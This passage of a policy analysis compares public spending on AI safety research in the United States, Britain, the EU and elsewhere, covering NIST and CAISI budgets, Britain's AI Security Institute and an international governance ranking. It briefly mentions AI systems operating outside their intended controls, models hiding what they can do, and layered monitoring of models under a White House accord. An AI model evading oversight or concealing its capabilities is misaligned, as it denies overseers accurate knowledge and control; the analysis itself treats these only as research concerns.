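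### Total spending on AI

Stanford HAI's count is broader than CSIS's because it includes military spending and contracts for AI products. By that count, federal spending on AI rose from about $80 million in 2013 to nearly $5.9 billion in 2024. Most of the growth came after 2020. The amounts below, in billions of dollars, are calculated from Stanford HAI's running totals.

| Year | Grants | Contracts | Other transaction agreements | Total |
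|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 1.24 |
| 2021 | 1.67 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 2.44 |
| 2022 | 3.35 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 4.00 |
| 2023 | 4.02 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 4.87 |
| 2024 | 5.05 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 5.86 |

Grants grew more than sevenfold in four years, while contracts have barely changed since 2021. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, provided 42% of the grant money (about $2.1 billion). NSF provided 38% (about $1.9 billion), and no other department provided much more than 6%. A lot of the health money probably went to medical research that uses AI rather than to research on AI itself.

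The Defense Department provided 2% of the grant money but 74% of the $810 million in contracts and other agreements. Altogether it spent about $700 million, or 12% of the total for 2024.

Excluding the Defense Department, grants alone came to about $4.9 billion in 2024, about 50% more than CSIS's figure for all non-defense AI research in 2025. Spending may have changed, but the sources probably also differ in what they count as AI research. A $55 million safety program would be 1.7% of the smaller total and 1.1% of the larger one.

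Two percentages in Stanford HAI's breakdown of the spending by state don't match its dollar figures. California received $2.37 billion in grants, Massachusetts $1.3 billion and New York about $1.15 billion. Together, these top three states received 30% of the $15.9 billion in grants from 2013 to 2024, but Stanford HAI gives their share as less than 16%. For contracts and other agreements, the top three states (Virginia, California and Maryland) received about 51%, not "nearly 60%".

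Grants are more concentrated than the report suggests, though less so than contracts. The three states that got 30% of the grant money have about a fifth of the US population. Massachusetts stands out, with 8% of the money and 2% of the population. That could be because funders favor its well-known universities, or because so many researchers work there.

### Safety money at NIST

President Trump signed the law funding NIST for fiscal year 2026 on January 23, almost four months into that year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). Congress instructed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for CAISI, the center that tests advanced models, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, puts CAISI's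 current budget slightly higher, at $11 million.

The $55 million is about 1.7% of CSIS's $3.3 billion, and CAISI's $10 million is about 0.3%. Both percentages compare 2026 funding with a 2025 total, because CSIS's figure ends in 2025. This probably doesn't distort them much. If funding for non-defense AI research grew by 20% in 2026, the $55 million would be 1.4% of it, and if it shrank by 20%, the share would be 2.1%.

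A bigger problem is that the $55 million covers AI research and measurement in general. Some of it may pay for work that has little to do with safety, in which case 1.7% is too high for NIST alone.

NIST's overall budget is a poor guide to how much it can spend on such work. Its appropriation rose by 60% in 2026, from $1,157 million to $1,847 million, but nearly all the growth was for local projects that members of Congress had requested, such as buildings and equipment at outside institutions. Gates and Szakal's figures show that money for NIST's own laboratory programs fell slightly, from $857 million to $844 million.

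### Safety research at other agencies

NSF and the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, have both run programs on AI safety. In 2023 NSF awarded $10.9 million through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program that private donors helped fund. DARPA has funded research on protecting machine learning from deliberate deception, and a later program looks for weaknesses in AI systems meant for the battlefield.

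Those programs are easy to identify by name, but safety projects funded by ordinary NSF machine learning grants are much harder to find.

The share of AI papers that are about safety gives a very rough idea of what NSF might spend on it. The Emerging Technology Observatory puts that share at about 4.5% for American articles. If the same share of NSF's $1.9 billion in AI grants went to safety, NSF would be spending about $86 million on it, more than NIST's entire $55 million. Adding the two would raise safety's share of CSIS's total from 1.7% to about 4.3%.

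Safety papers may cost more or less than other papers. If they cost half as much, NSF's safety spending would be about $44 million, and if they cost three times as much, it would be about $236 million. The gap between these guesses is more than three times NIST's minimum for AI, so a careful count of NSF's grants would improve our estimate of the national safety share more than a better figure for NIST would.

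Military spending needs separate treatment. If DARPA spent $50 million a year on AI safety, adding that to the civilian safety money would seem to raise safety's share by 1.5 percentage points, but only because CSIS's $3.3 billion leaves out the military's other AI research. An analyst who counts DARPA's safety projects should also count the Defense Department's other AI spending, such as its spending on drones that recognize targets.

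Funding for computing is also hard to classify, because safety researchers share the computing with other AI researchers. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress provided $30 million in 2026 for NAIRR, a computing resource for AI researchers. That is three times CAISI's maximum. If safety researchers used a tenth of it, NAIRR would add $3 million to the safety total.

Some oversight research may not look like AI research. For example, a study of how hospital staff respond to an AI system's mistakes might get its money from NSF's directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences. The president's 2027 budget would abolish that directorate. The House bill does not address the proposal, according to the *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) from COSSA, an association of social scientists. The Senate's draft rejects it. If the directorate closed, the country could lose research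 on how people supervise AI without any change in the government's reported AI spending.

### CAISI's budget for 2027

Congress began debating CAISI's funding in 2026. In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to House appropriators to ask for more money for NIST and CAISI, but didn't name an amount (ARI, 2026). Twenty-six organizations signed the letter, including universities, think tanks and the software company Workday.

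The president's request for 2027 would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programs as a whole from $844 million to $729 million. Funding for the laboratory programs other than CAISI would fall by about 16%. At least at NIST, the administration wanted to protect AI testing from cuts that would hit most other research.

However, CAISI would not spend all $28 million on safety. Gates and Szakal list tests for threats from cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which clearly count as evaluation. They also list analysis of advanced Chinese models, and they present the whole increase as a way to speed up innovation and help American AI dominate foreign competitors. Testers might look for dangerous flaws in a Chinese model, or they might just measure how far it lags behind American models.

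The House Appropriations Committee approved a smaller increase on May 13, by 32 votes to 28, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The committee's report on the bill (House Appropriations Committee, 2026) allows up to $15 million for CAISI, but that also has to cover a new grant program on securing AI chips and verifying their location. If those grants cost $5 million, CAISI would have $10 million for everything else, the same as in 2026.

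The committee would also give NIST 180 days to write a voluntary framework for managing the security of AI systems and publish guidance on the risks of open-source models. The same bill includes $275 million for local projects in NIST's research account, 18 times the most that CAISI could get.

These are the main proposals for 2027, in millions of dollars. The Senate figures come from a draft released in November.

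| | 2026 law | President's request | House committee | Senate draft |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NSF | 8,750 | 3,960 | 7,000 | 8,800 |
| NIST | 1,847 | 854 | 1,300 | 1,100 |
| CAISI | up to 10 | 28 | up to 15 | no figure in summary |

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a short summary of the draft, mentions AI as one reason for funding NIST and NSF but doesn't single out CAISI. Of the three plans, the president's request has the lowest figures for NSF and NIST but the highest known figure for CAISI. So the plan that spends the most on science may not be the one that spends the most on AI testing.

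The House Science Committee took up a separate bill to make CAISI permanent. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called that amount "insufficient" for the center's duties and proposed an amendment for $100 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He then withdrew the amendment. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but worried about the bill's chances. The committee unanimously approved the bill at $20 million a year.

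Even $100 million would have been about 3% of the total CSIS gives for non-defense AI research. Obernolte admitted that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needs. He also offered an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts it could hire, then withdrew that one too. The cap could matter as much as the money, since a testing center with a large budget and few experts would have to pay others to do much of its work.

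The bill would only authorize the money, so Congress would still have to appropriate it for CAISI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argues that the government could build the testing capacity it needs for about the price of one F-35A fighter jet. To raise CAISI's actual budget, IFP recommends a larger appropriation, a charitable foundation to support NIST, money from a Commerce Department fund for one-time expenses, and a transfer from elsewhere in NIST.

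A transfer to safety research would be the most direct example of funding one kind of research at the expense of another. But the 2026 law requires agencies to get the appropriations committees' approval before they cut or redirect money for any program listed in Congress's instructions. NIST could probably move money from unlisted work, but that might mean taking it from other laboratory research that is already shrinking.

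### No final budget yet

Congress has not settled the budget for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The House approved a stopgap bill to keep the government running until December 11 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). By December 7, House Republicans were proposing another that would last until March 31 (Brumidi Group, 2026, *Appropriations Update*). A dispute over farm legislation could complicate its passage.

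A stopgap usually keeps agencies at roughly the previous year's rate of spending. If this one passes, CAISI will probably operate for half of fiscal year 2027 on a budget of about $10 million a year. If Congress then gives it the full $28 million, CAISI would have spent $5 million in the first six months and have $23 million for the next six, so it would need to spend more than four times as fast. It could buy computing time quickly, but hiring experts and writing good tests take longer.

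Agencies can also leave appropriated money unspent. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, from the Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns for research funding, describes growing concern in Congress that agencies are delaying or redirecting money. The Senate's draft would require agencies to report more on how they spend it. Even a generous 2027 budget therefore wouldn't determine how much AI safety research NSF pays for.

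### $5 billion for AI in science

In July 2026, the White House pledged $5 billion to promote the use of AI in science. The money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). It will pay for research awards, scientific datasets and research facilities. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced the pledge at a hearing where he also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

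The pledge therefore comes at least partly from existing money, at a time when less may be available. If agencies had to find all $5 billion in one year, the pledge would exceed the president's entire request for NSF. Spread over five years, it would be $1 billion a year, or almost a third of CSIS's total for non-defense AI research.

There is no good evidence so far that a safety program lost money to it. Kovac doesn't name one, and the administration had asked for a larger CAISI budget three months earlier. Safety programs are more likely to have lost money at NSF than at NIST, because the White House named NSF as a source of the money and NSF also funds a lot of AI research. Lawmakers at the hearing asked about nearly $1 billion in grants that NSF had held up, and about large differences between planned and actual spending. Kratsios said he didn't know the details. Some of the delayed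 grants may be for safety research, but the delay doesn't prove that the money went to AI for science.

Whether the pledge hurts safety research depends on what agencies cut to pay for it. Suppose an agency spends $100 million on research, including $3 million on AI safety, and has to move $20 million to AI for science. Cutting everything by the same percentage would reduce safety funding to $2.4 million, while taking the whole $20 million from chemistry and astronomy would leave it at $3 million.

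Safety research could even gain funding. A chemist who uses an AI model to choose experiments needs to know when its predictions are wrong. If 5% of the $20 million paid for research on that problem, safety spending would rise by $1 million, to $3.4 million after the even cut or $4 million after the cut to other sciences. But work on reliable chemical predictions might not help researchers find out whether an advanced model is hiding what it can do.

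To see which of these happened, someone would need to compare each agency's plan for safety research before July 2026 with its spending afterward. The best evidence would be a program that reviewers and managers had approved before it lost its money to an AI-for-science project. A general fall in NSF's safety grants would be weaker evidence, because the president was also asking Congress to cut the agency's budget by 55%.

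### Letting political appointees choose grants

The same hearing covered a proposed rule from OMB, the White House budget office. According to Kovac, the rule would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which research proposals get federal money. The 2025 executive order on grants already gave appointees a say, but a formal rule would be harder for a later president to undo, because an agency generally has to go through a public process to replace one.

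Thousands of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, have criticized the proposal as harmful to American science. Kratsios defended it by arguing that fewer grants now go to groundbreaking or unusual ideas, and said that NSF would keep choosing projects on merit. Critics of capability-following funding often make a similar complaint, that reviewers prefer established people with predictable projects. The NIH study by Azoulay and Greenblatt gives some support to the worry that reviewers avoid risk, although it found that novel research did well.

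Still, appointees wouldn't necessarily favor newcomers. They could choose the country's most famous lab, a promising student or a project in a senator's home state. Under capability-following funding, a team can improve its chances by publishing papers and building working systems, but if appointees decide, its chances may depend more on whether its subject matches the administration's priorities.

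For example, a university group with ten years of experience testing AI systems might compete for a grant with a new group that has only a pilot study. Reviewers who reward past success would choose the experienced group. An appointee who wants to expose flaws in Chinese models might choose the new group because it proposes to do that. A later appointee who thinks safety testing slows down American companies might reject both, despite the experienced group's record, and the safety budget would then shrink for reasons unrelated to capacity.

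Frequent changes in priorities would especially hurt research that takes years. A team that maintains secret test questions might win its first grant under one administration and lose its renewal under the next, even if the tests worked well.

The Stand Up for Science Foundation says the Senate's 2027 bills would neither repeal nor pause the rule, but would keep the overhead rates that universities negotiated for 2024. These rates determine how much a grant pays toward shared costs such as buildings and administration. The provision would make it hard for OMB to reduce those payments, but appointees could still decide who gets the grants.

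## What the United Kingdom, the European Union and other governments spend

Congress argued for much of 2026 over whether to give CAISI $10 million, $15 million or $28 million. In October, the British government announced an extra £120 million (about $160 million) for its own testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI). Britain is therefore probably a counterexample to the claim that governments neglect safety research, but most of the money it announced that month was for using AI, and much less was for finding out whether AI is safe.

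### The October 2026 package

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out the main items on October 24, four days before the annual Budget. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the total at about £600 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the items and got £621 million, though the government didn't present that sum as a total.

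| Item | £ million | What it pays for |
|---|---:|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | A lab that uses AI to detect biological threats (100), and disease tracking and medical countermeasures (65) |
| AISI | 120 | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Using AI to find security weaknesses in infrastructure and the economy |
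| National Cyber Shield | 60 | AI agents for cyber defense, including a 25 challenge fund |
| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 | Investing in British AI companies |
| Research and procurement | 60 | AI research and government contracts |
| Local partnerships | 30 | AI projects backed by regional mayors |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 | Research on AI's economic effects |
| Chip design academy | 18 | Training chip designers |
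| Challenge prize | 15 | AI tools for public problems, starting with healthcare |
| **Total** | **621** | |

The first four items are for security and come to £415 million, or 67% of the total. But only AISI's money, 19% of the total, is clearly for testing and studying AI itself. The other three mostly fund the use of AI to protect something else, such as a power grid or a hospital.

That 19% could be a little low. The £60 million for research and procurement may include some safety research. The Cyber Shield money will also help fund planning for a "regulatory sandbox", a controlled setting where companies can try out AI agents for cyber defense, and those trials might show how reliably the agents behave. If a quarter of each item counted as safety research, the share would rise to 24%.

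The package's pathogen-detection lab won't help researchers find out whether a model hides what it can do or whether its safeguards work, and Britain would have some use for disease tracking even if AI had never been invented. A supporter of the package could still say that all £415 million reduces the harm AI might do, since tests won't catch every dangerous model and a government can't recall one that people have already downloaded. If someone uses such a model to make a pathogen, the lab could spot it early, which is a good reason to build it.

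The biosecurity lab will get private help too. OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing and model credits, according to EconoTimes, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. None of this is cash or public spending. Counting it as part of the package would lower AISI's share from 19% to 15% without changing AISI's funding. Credits may cost the companies less than their face value, and they introduce more people to the companies' models.

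### What the Budget added

The Budget on October 28 confirmed AISI's £120 million and took the package to more than £700 million (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*). It included £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. Another £24 million will improve cyber security in places such as hospitals and schools. These two items bring the list to £685 million. The rest may include the expansion of the National Cyber Security Centre in Manchester, for which Reuters found no figure.

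The new unit is harder to classify than the biosecurity lab. It deals with AI that escapes human control, a central concern of safety research, and it has to develop ways of monitoring AI agents. But most of its staff may end up waiting for incidents or responding to them rather than doing research. The safety share of the longer list would be 23% if all of the unit's money counted as safety research and 18% if none of it did.

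AISI is also taking on some of this emergency work. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes AISI working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond when AI agents cause an incident. AISI's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models at the same time. If emergency planning takes up more of their time, AISI's research could grow more slowly than its budget.

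### AISI's budget from year to year

HM Treasury's announcement gives no years for the £120 million, so its effect on AISI's annual budget is unclear. The government's earlier Spending Review, in 2025, gave AISI £240 million of the £2 billion for the national AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If AISI receives the same amount each year, it gets £60 million (about $80 million) annually, eight times the most that CAISI could get in 2026.

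If the extra £120 million were spread evenly over the last three of those years, AISI's budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If AISI had to spend it all in 2027–28, its budget would triple to £180 million, then fall back to £60 million the next year. This would be much worse for an institute that depends on experienced staff, since few people would leave a good job for a post that might last a year.

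AISI produces a lot of research. Its first report on trends in advanced AI, published in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 systems, according to Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. AISI also makes grants to outside researchers, including for alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Any grants it pays from its own budget are already included in the £240 million.

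The British total would also include safety spending outside AISI, such as the Safeguarded AI program at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA is a "high risk, high-reward" funder, and its initial budget was £800 million over five years, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses*. Out-Law News reported that ARIA would get at least £1 billion under the 2025 review. If ARIA spent 5% of £1 billion on safety, that would add £50 million to the British total, about a fifth of AISI's allocation in the same review.

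### Computing power and British companies

The same Spending Review allocated considerably more to building AI than to testing it. The table compares AISI's funding with other large commitments and includes the EU's planned computing centers for scale.

| Commitment | Amount | Years | Purpose | Who decides where the money goes |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 settlement | £240 million | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Testing and research on advanced AI | Ministers give it directly to AISI |
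| AISI, October 2026 | £120 million | Not given in the announcement | More of the same, plus technical standards | Ministers give it directly to AISI |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | From November 2025 | Investing in and supporting British AI companies | The unit chooses companies |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | Up to £750 million | From the 2025 review | Computing for scientists at all British universities | Ministers chose the site |
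| UKRI funding for frontier technologies | Nearly £4 billion | Until 2029–30 | AI, quantum, semiconductors and other fields | UKRI, through its own programs |
| EU "gigafactories" | About €30 billion | Planned | Seven large AI computing centers | Public bodies and private investors |

AISI doesn't have to compete with capability teams for its £240 million, because ministers have reserved the money for it. Capability-following funding is more visible in the Sovereign AI Unit, which the government created to support "national AI champions", according to Civil Service World. A company generally has to show some promise to be considered a future champion. Safety companies could qualify too, for example by selling tests of AI agents to banks.

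In October, however, AISI got an extra £120 million, while the Sovereign AI Fund got an extra £60 million. If the fund and the unit share one budget, the government's planned spending on British AI companies fell from about £2.10 to about £1.60 for every £1 it gives AISI. This change is difficult to explain if capability funding always crowds out safety research.

British spending on computing may also help safety researchers. The government is expanding its AI Research Resource twentyfold, and its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* describes the resource as free public computing for researchers, businesses and start-ups. The Edinburgh machine will serve scientists at all British universities. If safety researchers got 5% of its time, they would receive computing worth up to £37.5 million, more than half of AISI's average yearly budget before the October increase. But the plan's general description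 does not guarantee them that share.

### Britain's safety share

AISI's £240 million is 12% of the £2 billion for the AI plan. This share isn't directly comparable to the 1.7% for NIST in the United States, because the American total covers research across the government, while the £2 billion leaves out much of the AI research that British universities do with ordinary grants. Including that research in the total would lower the British percentage.

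Most of those grants come from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder. According to the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan*, UKRI has nearly £4 billion until 2029–30 for frontier technologies, which include AI, quantum technologies, engineering biology and several others. The percentages below show AISI's share of different totals. The last column adds the October money, using the £621 million that EconoTimes lists for the package.

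| What the total includes | Share with AISI at £240 million | Share with AISI at £360 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| The AI plan | 12% | 14% |
| The AI plan and a quarter of UKRI's frontier technology money | 8% | 10% |
| The AI plan and all of UKRI's frontier technology money | 4% | 5% |
| All government research spending (£86 billion over four years) | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The third row deliberately puts Britain in an unfavorable light by counting quantum computers and new kinds of yeast as AI. Even so, AISI's share is 4 or 5%. The rough American estimate that included NSF's grants was about 4.3%, so Britain's lead could be small if NSF funds as much safety research as its share of papers suggests. However, the British figures leave out any safety research that UKRI or ARIA supports.

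Britain looks more generous in absolute amounts. If AISI gets £360 million over four years, that is £90 million a year, or about $120 million. NIST's $55 million and the rough guess of $86 million for NSF add up to $141 million. One British institute would therefore have almost as much as those two American agencies spend on safety, although Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's.

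### Cuts to science and "big bets"

The October Budget raised AISI's funding but cut the budget that pays for most British research. Research counts as capital spending in Britain, and in June 2026 the government had already decided to take 1% from every department's capital budget over four years to help pay for defense. The October Budget took a further 1% for the years 2027–28 to 2029–30 (Coe 2026, *The Budget*).

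The department responsible for science has a capital allocation of £62 billion over the four years. A 1% cut to that is £620 million, and another 1% cut in three of the four years is about £465 million. Together they come to a little over £1 billion, in line with Coe's estimate. The department hadn't yet decided where the cuts would fall, but it gives most of its capital to UKRI.

Safety research would still gain funding overall if everyone took the same proportional cut of about 1.7%. AISI would lose roughly £4 million of its £240 million but gain £120 million. A university safety lab with £1 million from UKRI would lose £17,000. A more serious risk is that UKRI protects its largest programs and cancels smaller ones, which might include most of its safety projects. UKRI has so far shown no sign of planning this.

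The cuts could also raise safety's share of research spending. If total research spending falls to pay for defense while AISI's budget grows, both changes raise that share, but neither would show that British reviewers had become keener on safety proposals.

UKRI must also concentrate £1 billion on what the Budget calls "big bets", directing money to priority clusters in line with the government's industrial strategy. Earlier announcements described these as "world-leading clusters", so this is capability-following funding applied to places. Coe expects the £1 billion to come from UKRI's existing money for government priorities and innovation. An AI safety group in a city with a famous technology cluster might gain funding, and an equally good group elsewhere could lose it, without any reviewer having compared the two.

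The effect depends on how ministers define a cluster, which they hadn't done by the end of October. If they chose AI safety as a strength of London, where AISI and several leading AI companies have offices, the policy could bring more money to the field. Coe also mentions the science minister's enthusiasm for "fewer, longer awards". Longer awards would suit teams that have to keep replacing old test questions, but a new team would find it harder to win its first award if there were fewer available.

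### The European Union

The European Union plans to spend far more on computing than Britain does. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe plans to build seven AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centers, for about €30 billion. Private investors will pay for part of that, so the full sum shouldn't be counted as public spending when calculating the share that goes to AI safety.

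Suppose public money covers a third of the cost, or €10 billion, and the EU reserves 2% of the computing time it has paid for. Safety researchers would then get computing worth €200 million.

There is no official figure for EU safety research to compare with this, because the EU doesn't even label its AI spending consistently. A project on reliable AI for hospitals, for example, might be funded through a health program and not have "safety" in its title.

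The EU also gets some testing done without paying for it. Since August 2025, its AI Act has placed obligations on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. If a company spends €5 million on tests to comply, the money doesn't appear in any public budget. The EU does need people who can judge the quality of those tests, and the Commission's AI Office does some of that work. Their salaries pay for oversight, but most of it could hardly be called research.

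Budgets are a poor guide to how much safety work goes on in a country with strict rules. A government that makes companies test their own models could have a tiny safety budget and plenty of testing, though it would still have reason to pay for some independent tests. Qiao and colleagues describe Chinese rules for generative AI services, the labeling of AI-generated content and the use of AI agents. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and Singapore has a sandbox for evaluating generative AI.

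### An international comparison

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* is the broadest recent comparison of what governments do about the risks of advanced AI. The World Internet Conference, an international organization based in China, published it in November 2026. It covers 24 countries, including Canada, China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It doesn't cover the EU as a whole, but it credits France, Germany and Italy with EU regulations that apply directly to them.

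Qiao and colleagues asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, grouped under 22 indicators. The two questions about money are whether the government has published a dedicated budget for governing AI, which can include money for a national safety institute, and whether it has dedicated funding for AI safety research. A country would get a "yes" whether its program was £1 million or £300 million.

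Each indicator then gets a grade from S, the best, down to D. The grade depends on which answers are "yes", rather than on how many. The table shows how the rules apply to safety research. Its last column shows whether the grade alone is enough to tell if the country has dedicated funding.

| Grade | What the country has | Dedicated funding for safety research? |
|---|---|---|
| S | A national research body or program, dedicated funding, an official method for assessing risks, and a recent official report | Yes |
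| A | A national research body or program, a recent official report, and either dedicated funding or an official method, but not both | Can't tell |
| B | A national body, an official method or a recent official report, but not enough for an A | Can't tell |
| C | None of those three, but domestic research papers or international cooperation | Can't tell |
| D | None of the above | Can't tell |

Nearly half of the 24 countries got an S or an A for safety research, and Qiao and colleagues describe these countries as having "relatively stable arrangements". The grades don't show how many countries have dedicated funding. A country can get an A without any if it has a national institute, a recent report and an official way of classifying risks, and some countries with lower grades may have funding that the grade doesn't reflect.

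For example, a government might give universities £100 million for safety research without setting up a national body or program, or publishing a method or report of its own. It would get a C as long as its researchers published papers. Another government whose five-person institute had written one report and a list of risks would get an A, even with no dedicated research fund. The first government probably does more for safety research, but the second has more of the institutions that count toward the grade.

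Similarly, a country whose one "yes" was a public budget for governing AI would get only a D for government organization and resources. This should be rare, since a government that sets aside money usually gives it to a permanent body, and the two together are enough for a B.

More money doesn't improve a grade once the answer is "yes". Qiao and colleagues counted institutions as they stood on August 31, 2026, so they didn't include Britain's October package. Its extra £120 million for AISI would not have changed Britain's answers to the two questions about money anyway, because AISI already had £240 million. Britain could keep the same two answers even if it cut AISI to £1 million a year.

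A "no" is also weaker evidence than a "yes", because it means the researchers found nothing in the sources they searched, mainly official documents. Qiao and colleagues warn that governments differ in how much they publish and that an arrangement may exist even if nobody found it. A country that funds safety research through a confidential defense program or general AI grants could easily appear to spend nothing.

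High-income countries did better overall, and Qiao and colleagues count safety research and evaluation among their strengths. This is as expected, since wealthy countries have more researchers and more money for specialist institutes. The other groups are less informative about the countries with the biggest AI programs. China is in a group of eight that includes Brazil, Mexico and South Africa. India is in a group of three with Egypt and Ethiopia, so each country's grade accounts for a third of the group's result on each indicator.

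Most of the writing group works at Chinese institutions, although Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the three leaders, is at Cambridge. Another leader, Zeng, is at a Beijing institute for AI safety whose work might count in China's favor. But the rules are published, so an outsider with the same documents can check whether a country deserves its grade.

Evaluation looks weaker than safety research in general. Fewer than 40% of the countries (at most nine) had relatively stable arrangements for attacking AI systems to find their flaws, testing complete systems and auditing their safety. Only about a fifth had such arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI. Qiao and colleagues attribute the uneven progress partly to the need for specialist teams, tools that take time to build and "sustained investment".

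Even a high grade for evaluation doesn't require public spending. Companies' published test results can count toward it, so a country with two large AI developers could get an A because both test their own models, even if the government employs no one able to repeat those tests.

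## Whether selection rules explain the budgets

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) received an extra £120 million in October 2026 because the chancellor of the exchequer, Britain's finance minister, put the money in the Budget. No reviewer first compared the institute with a lab that builds AI models. Congress also set CAISI's $10 million limit for 2026 directly. Rules that favor proven applicants apply later, when reviewers choose among proposals, so even a strong bias toward track records can't explain why AISI is so much bigger than CAISI.

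### Budget decisions and grant decisions

A country's public spending on AI safety research, *S*, has two parts:

*S* = *D* + *sG*

Here *D* is the money that politicians give directly to safety bodies, *G* is the AI research money that people compete for, and *s* is the share of *G* that safety proposals win. Politicians set *D* and *G*, while capability-following selection affects *s*.

Suppose reviewers' preference for track records costs safety researchers a fifth of the grant money they would otherwise win. If the rough guess based on American papers is right and NSF spends about $86 million on safety, it would spend about $107 million without that preference. The extra $21 million is twice CAISI's limit for 2026. For Britain, suppose a quarter of UKRI's money for frontier technologies goes to AI, and safety gets the same share of that money as it has of British AI papers. Removing the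 same preference would then raise safety grants from about £8 million to £10 million a year. AISI gets about £60 million a year without competing for it.

The one-fifth penalty is invented, but the difference between the countries doesn't depend on it. The United States awards much more of its safety spending through grant competitions, so biased reviewers could do more damage there.

AISI also gives grants to outside researchers, and its reviewers may prefer experienced teams. That preference would affect which safety researchers get the money, but not how much the field gets.

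### How track records could influence politicians

Politicians can favor proven performers too. Successful AI companies, for example, can afford lobbyists, who might steer public money toward capability research. The best evidence of their influence concerns rules instead of budgets. A draft executive order in May 2026 would have given the US government 90 days to examine advanced models before release. President Trump delayed signing it after industry pushback, according to a consultant cited by PPC Land, and the version he signed allows 30 days. This suggests that companies can change AI policy, but it doesn't show they have diverted money from safety research. Some business lobbying has gone the other way, as when Workday signed the April letter asking for more money for CAISI. A researcher could compare companies' lobbying disclosures with later changes to particular budget lines.

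Governments also set money aside for national champions. HM Treasury quotes Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that the country must not rely entirely on foreign technology. The Sovereign AI Fund is one result. A preference for capacity does shape this budget, because ministers decide how much to reserve for such companies before any apply. But in the same announcement, the government gave AISI twice as much new money as the fund.

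AISI may itself be a kind of champion. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) found that it already had dozens of researchers, including some of the world's best AI safety experts, when its American counterpart had around a dozen staff. If AISI is a champion, a British minister who likes to back success could do so by funding it, and capability-following funding has increased British safety spending.

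This can't explain how AISI got its head start. It also fits American decisions badly, because the president asked for nearly three times as much money for CAISI while proposing to cut NIST's much older laboratory programs.

### Competition between countries

A government that fears falling behind may spend on stronger AI and treat safety as a distraction. Trump expressed this worry when he explained why he canceled the May signing of the executive order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he didn't want to endanger that lead, according to Newsday. But he was talking about the order, and a president could dislike safety reviews that delay new models without objecting to safety research.

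Competition can also be an argument for safety research. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), the April letter to appropriators, argued that fully funding NIST's work on AI testing and interpretability was critically important to maintaining America's edge. Narayan wants Britain to lead the world in AI safety and security. Trying to be the best at testing models might be reasonable for a country that can't match American companies in building them.

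If competition lowers safety spending, countries with leading AI companies should give safety a smaller share of their research money than similar countries without them. Safety's share should also fall after a foreign rival makes a big advance, though the share for testing the rival's models may not. If safety budgets rise instead, officials probably see testing as part of the competition.

### Making companies pay

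Officials may believe that the companies building advanced AI should pay to make it safe. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, is good evidence of that attitude. It has four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

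The accord set no deadlines. After a December 3 meeting with the administration, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The word "hire" implies that each company will pay its own auditor. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

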